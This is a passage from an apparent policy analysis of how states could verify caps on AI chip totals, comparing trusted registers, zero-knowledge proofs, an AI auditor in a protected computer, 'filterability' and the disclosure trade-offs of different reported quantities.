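The body would also find it hard to keep a total secret after a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting violations to the UN Security Council. A body for AI would probably also have to persuade governments to act. If China rejected a finding against it, other governments would want to see the evidence, including the count of its chips.

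Governments must trust the body that holds their registers. The CIA reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams in Iraq, so a state might expect spies among the staff. The MIRI draft treaty would give the United States and China each some influence over the people who hold the other's register.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, compared inspection arrangements in arms control agreements. They found that the best predictor of the type of inspection was whether the agreement was between two states or many. International bodies also played an unusually large role between adversaries, which the team took as a sign that credibility matters. They recommend starting with government oversight of labs under bilateral agreements while building multilateral institutions. The study came out of a short research sprint and is only suggestive, but if its advice is right,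 the first agreements would need a trusted body to hold the totals before one exists.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. It could partly replace a trusted institution. A state could record the number of chips in each data centre in a sealed form that nobody can read and the state can't change later. It could then prove that the sealed numbers add up to less than 2 million. Inspectors would visit a few data centres at random, and the state would unseal the numbers for those sites for comparison.

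The proof would limit what Washington learns from how China demonstrates compliance, but Washington would still learn that China is within the cap and revise its beliefs accordingly.

The proof also could not show that the list of data centres is complete, so a state could hide one and still give a valid proof about the others. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies a similar difficulty in other fields. In one example, an AI system drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit for work, and the employer wants to check it without seeing sensitive information. The check still depends on a physician's judgment, which a proof can't replace. In another, a company wants evidence that a drug molecule has the claimed properties, and somebody has to test it in a laboratory. For a compute total, the equivalent is a physical count of the chips.

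*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a more flexible method. An AI auditor runs inside a protected part of a computer, reads the secret data, answers true-or-false questions about it and keeps a tamper-evident record of its answers. Each answer reveals at most one bit, and a limit on the number of questions caps the leak at about 80 bits a session.

Eighty bits is very little if the secret is a large body of computer code, but it is more than enough to reveal a national total. A rival that knew China had between 1.15 and 3 million H100e could ask whether the number was above the midpoint, then keep halving the remaining range in the same way. After 21 yes-or-no questions it would have the exact number, and it could still ask 59 more. An agreement between states would therefore have to fix the questions in advance as well as limit how many can be asked.

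One of the method's two modes also sends some of the work to an outside model, such as GPT or Gemini, whose provider then sees part of the data. Beijing would hardly accept an American provider in that role. The other mode keeps everything inside the protected computer, but both governments would still have to trust that computer.

Zero-knowledge proofs are not ready for the largest AI workloads. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes repeating computations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, and would replace the first two with zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they become viable". Proving a claim about a short list of chip counts would be far easier than proving what a data centre computed for three months, so these proofs could probably be used for capacity totals earlier than for usage totals.

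### Filterability and the demand for access

Researchers disagree about how far better tools can prove compliance without revealing other secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. This is most plausible for the contents of models and data, which an inspector doesn't need to see to count chips. A capped total is harder to protect because the number being kept secret is also the evidence of compliance.

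Daley is more cautious. He asks for "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system uses technical and institutional means to separate the compliance claim from everything else inspectors might learn, so that nobody has to rely on a promise to ignore the rest. The inspected state could also check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley thinks it is still a conjecture that AI monitoring could achieve this against a determined state.

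Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Measuring leaks task by task is a useful start because it would let negotiators compare methods by their results. But he points out that success on these tasks doesn't show that a whole monitoring regime could be filtered. An agreement would involve repeated questions over many years, and a rival would combine the answers with its own intelligence. He wants the technical body to test for leaks under those conditions and to limit how long anyone keeps the data.

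Without such safeguards, Daley expects a feedback loop. A state that fears what its rival could infer restricts the data it provides. The rival then becomes less certain that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first state more afraid of what its rival could infer. Better AI analysis makes the loop worse, because software that can find a forbidden training run can also infer more from records of permitted activity.

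His example of how doubt can grow is the debate over a nuclear test ban. A state could make an underground explosion harder to detect with seismographs by setting it off in a large cavity, which muffled it. Nobody knew how practical this was, because that depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining chance of it as unacceptable, while supporters emphasised how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught.

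A compute cap would probably provoke the same argument. China's two official totals for June 2026 differed by 217,000 H100e. An American opponent of the cap could describe that gap as a hidden force large enough for several frontier training runs, and a supporter could reply that two offices had counted different buildings. More data would settle the dispute but also reveal more about China.

Daley proposes that both sides test detection methods together before they take fixed positions, using agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat. He notes that scientists spent two decades on methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted, and warns that AI agreements can't wait that long. Joint tests might not stop opponents from inventing a new technical objection each time the two governments came close to an agreement, but they would make it harder.

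A total might contribute less to the loop than most other data, because a state has less to fear from releasing it. But every way of removing doubt about a total, such as lists of sites or random inspections, requires more access.

### Ranking the quantities

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns chips less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used. The estimates for China support this view, because the upper limit on the largest possible training run was about one-twelfth as high when calculated from the usage total as from the capacity total. But an ownership declaration that includes locations could expose military sites.

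The table ranks four quantities that could be reported under an agreement that caps each country's chips. The ranks are judgments based on the evidence and examples above, not measurements.

| Reported quantity | Usefulness (1 = most useful) | What it reveals (1 = least) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity total | 1 | 3 | A verifier can't trust it without separate checks |
| Share of the cap | 2 | 2 | Anyone who knows the cap can work out the total |
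| Match or mismatch between records | 3 | 1 | An honest inventory can still be over the cap |
| Usage total | 4 | 4 | It concerns past use, and a state could disguise workloads |

An exact share of a public cap reveals as much as a capacity total, because 80% of a 2 million H100e cap is 1.6 million H100e. The share ranks lower on both scales only if the state reports it in bands. A band of 75% to 100% would mean between 1.5 and 2 million H100e, which is still much narrower than the range of outside estimates for China. Bands also hide the approach to the cap, so a verifier would get less warning before a state crossed it.

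A cap that depends on the rival's total would lead both countries to report their totals. If an agreement adopted John Moolenaar's 10% limit, China's official total for 2025 would exceed it if the United States had 14 million H100e, but not if it had 17 million. China could not calculate its share without the American total.

Usage totals rank last on both scales for a capacity cap, because they give a rival a closer view of training and a verifier learns little from them about how many chips a country has. They would be much more useful if the agreement limited total training compute, but inspectors would also need to check the logs behind them. Scher and Thiergart consider a registry in which data centres record only basic information, such as whether a job was training or inference, which project it belonged to and how large it was. They think an operator could probably falsify it, for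 example by splitting one large job into several that look separate, and they say it "does not provide strong guarantees". A stronger registry would reveal more about the lab's work.

Even an accurate usage total could arrive too late to warn a rival. Daley points out that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A capacity total can at least show, before a run starts, that a state has enough chips for it.

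Match-or-mismatch checks would reveal the least, and they would add the most where a state already publishes its total. Beijing has announced a capacity total for years but has never let outsiders check it, so it would lose nothing by repeating the number in an agreement. A sample check that confirmed 1.6 million H100e would still give Washington new information by ruling out 3 million. By the earlier arithmetic, that would remove most of the three-month uncertainty about how far China is behind.
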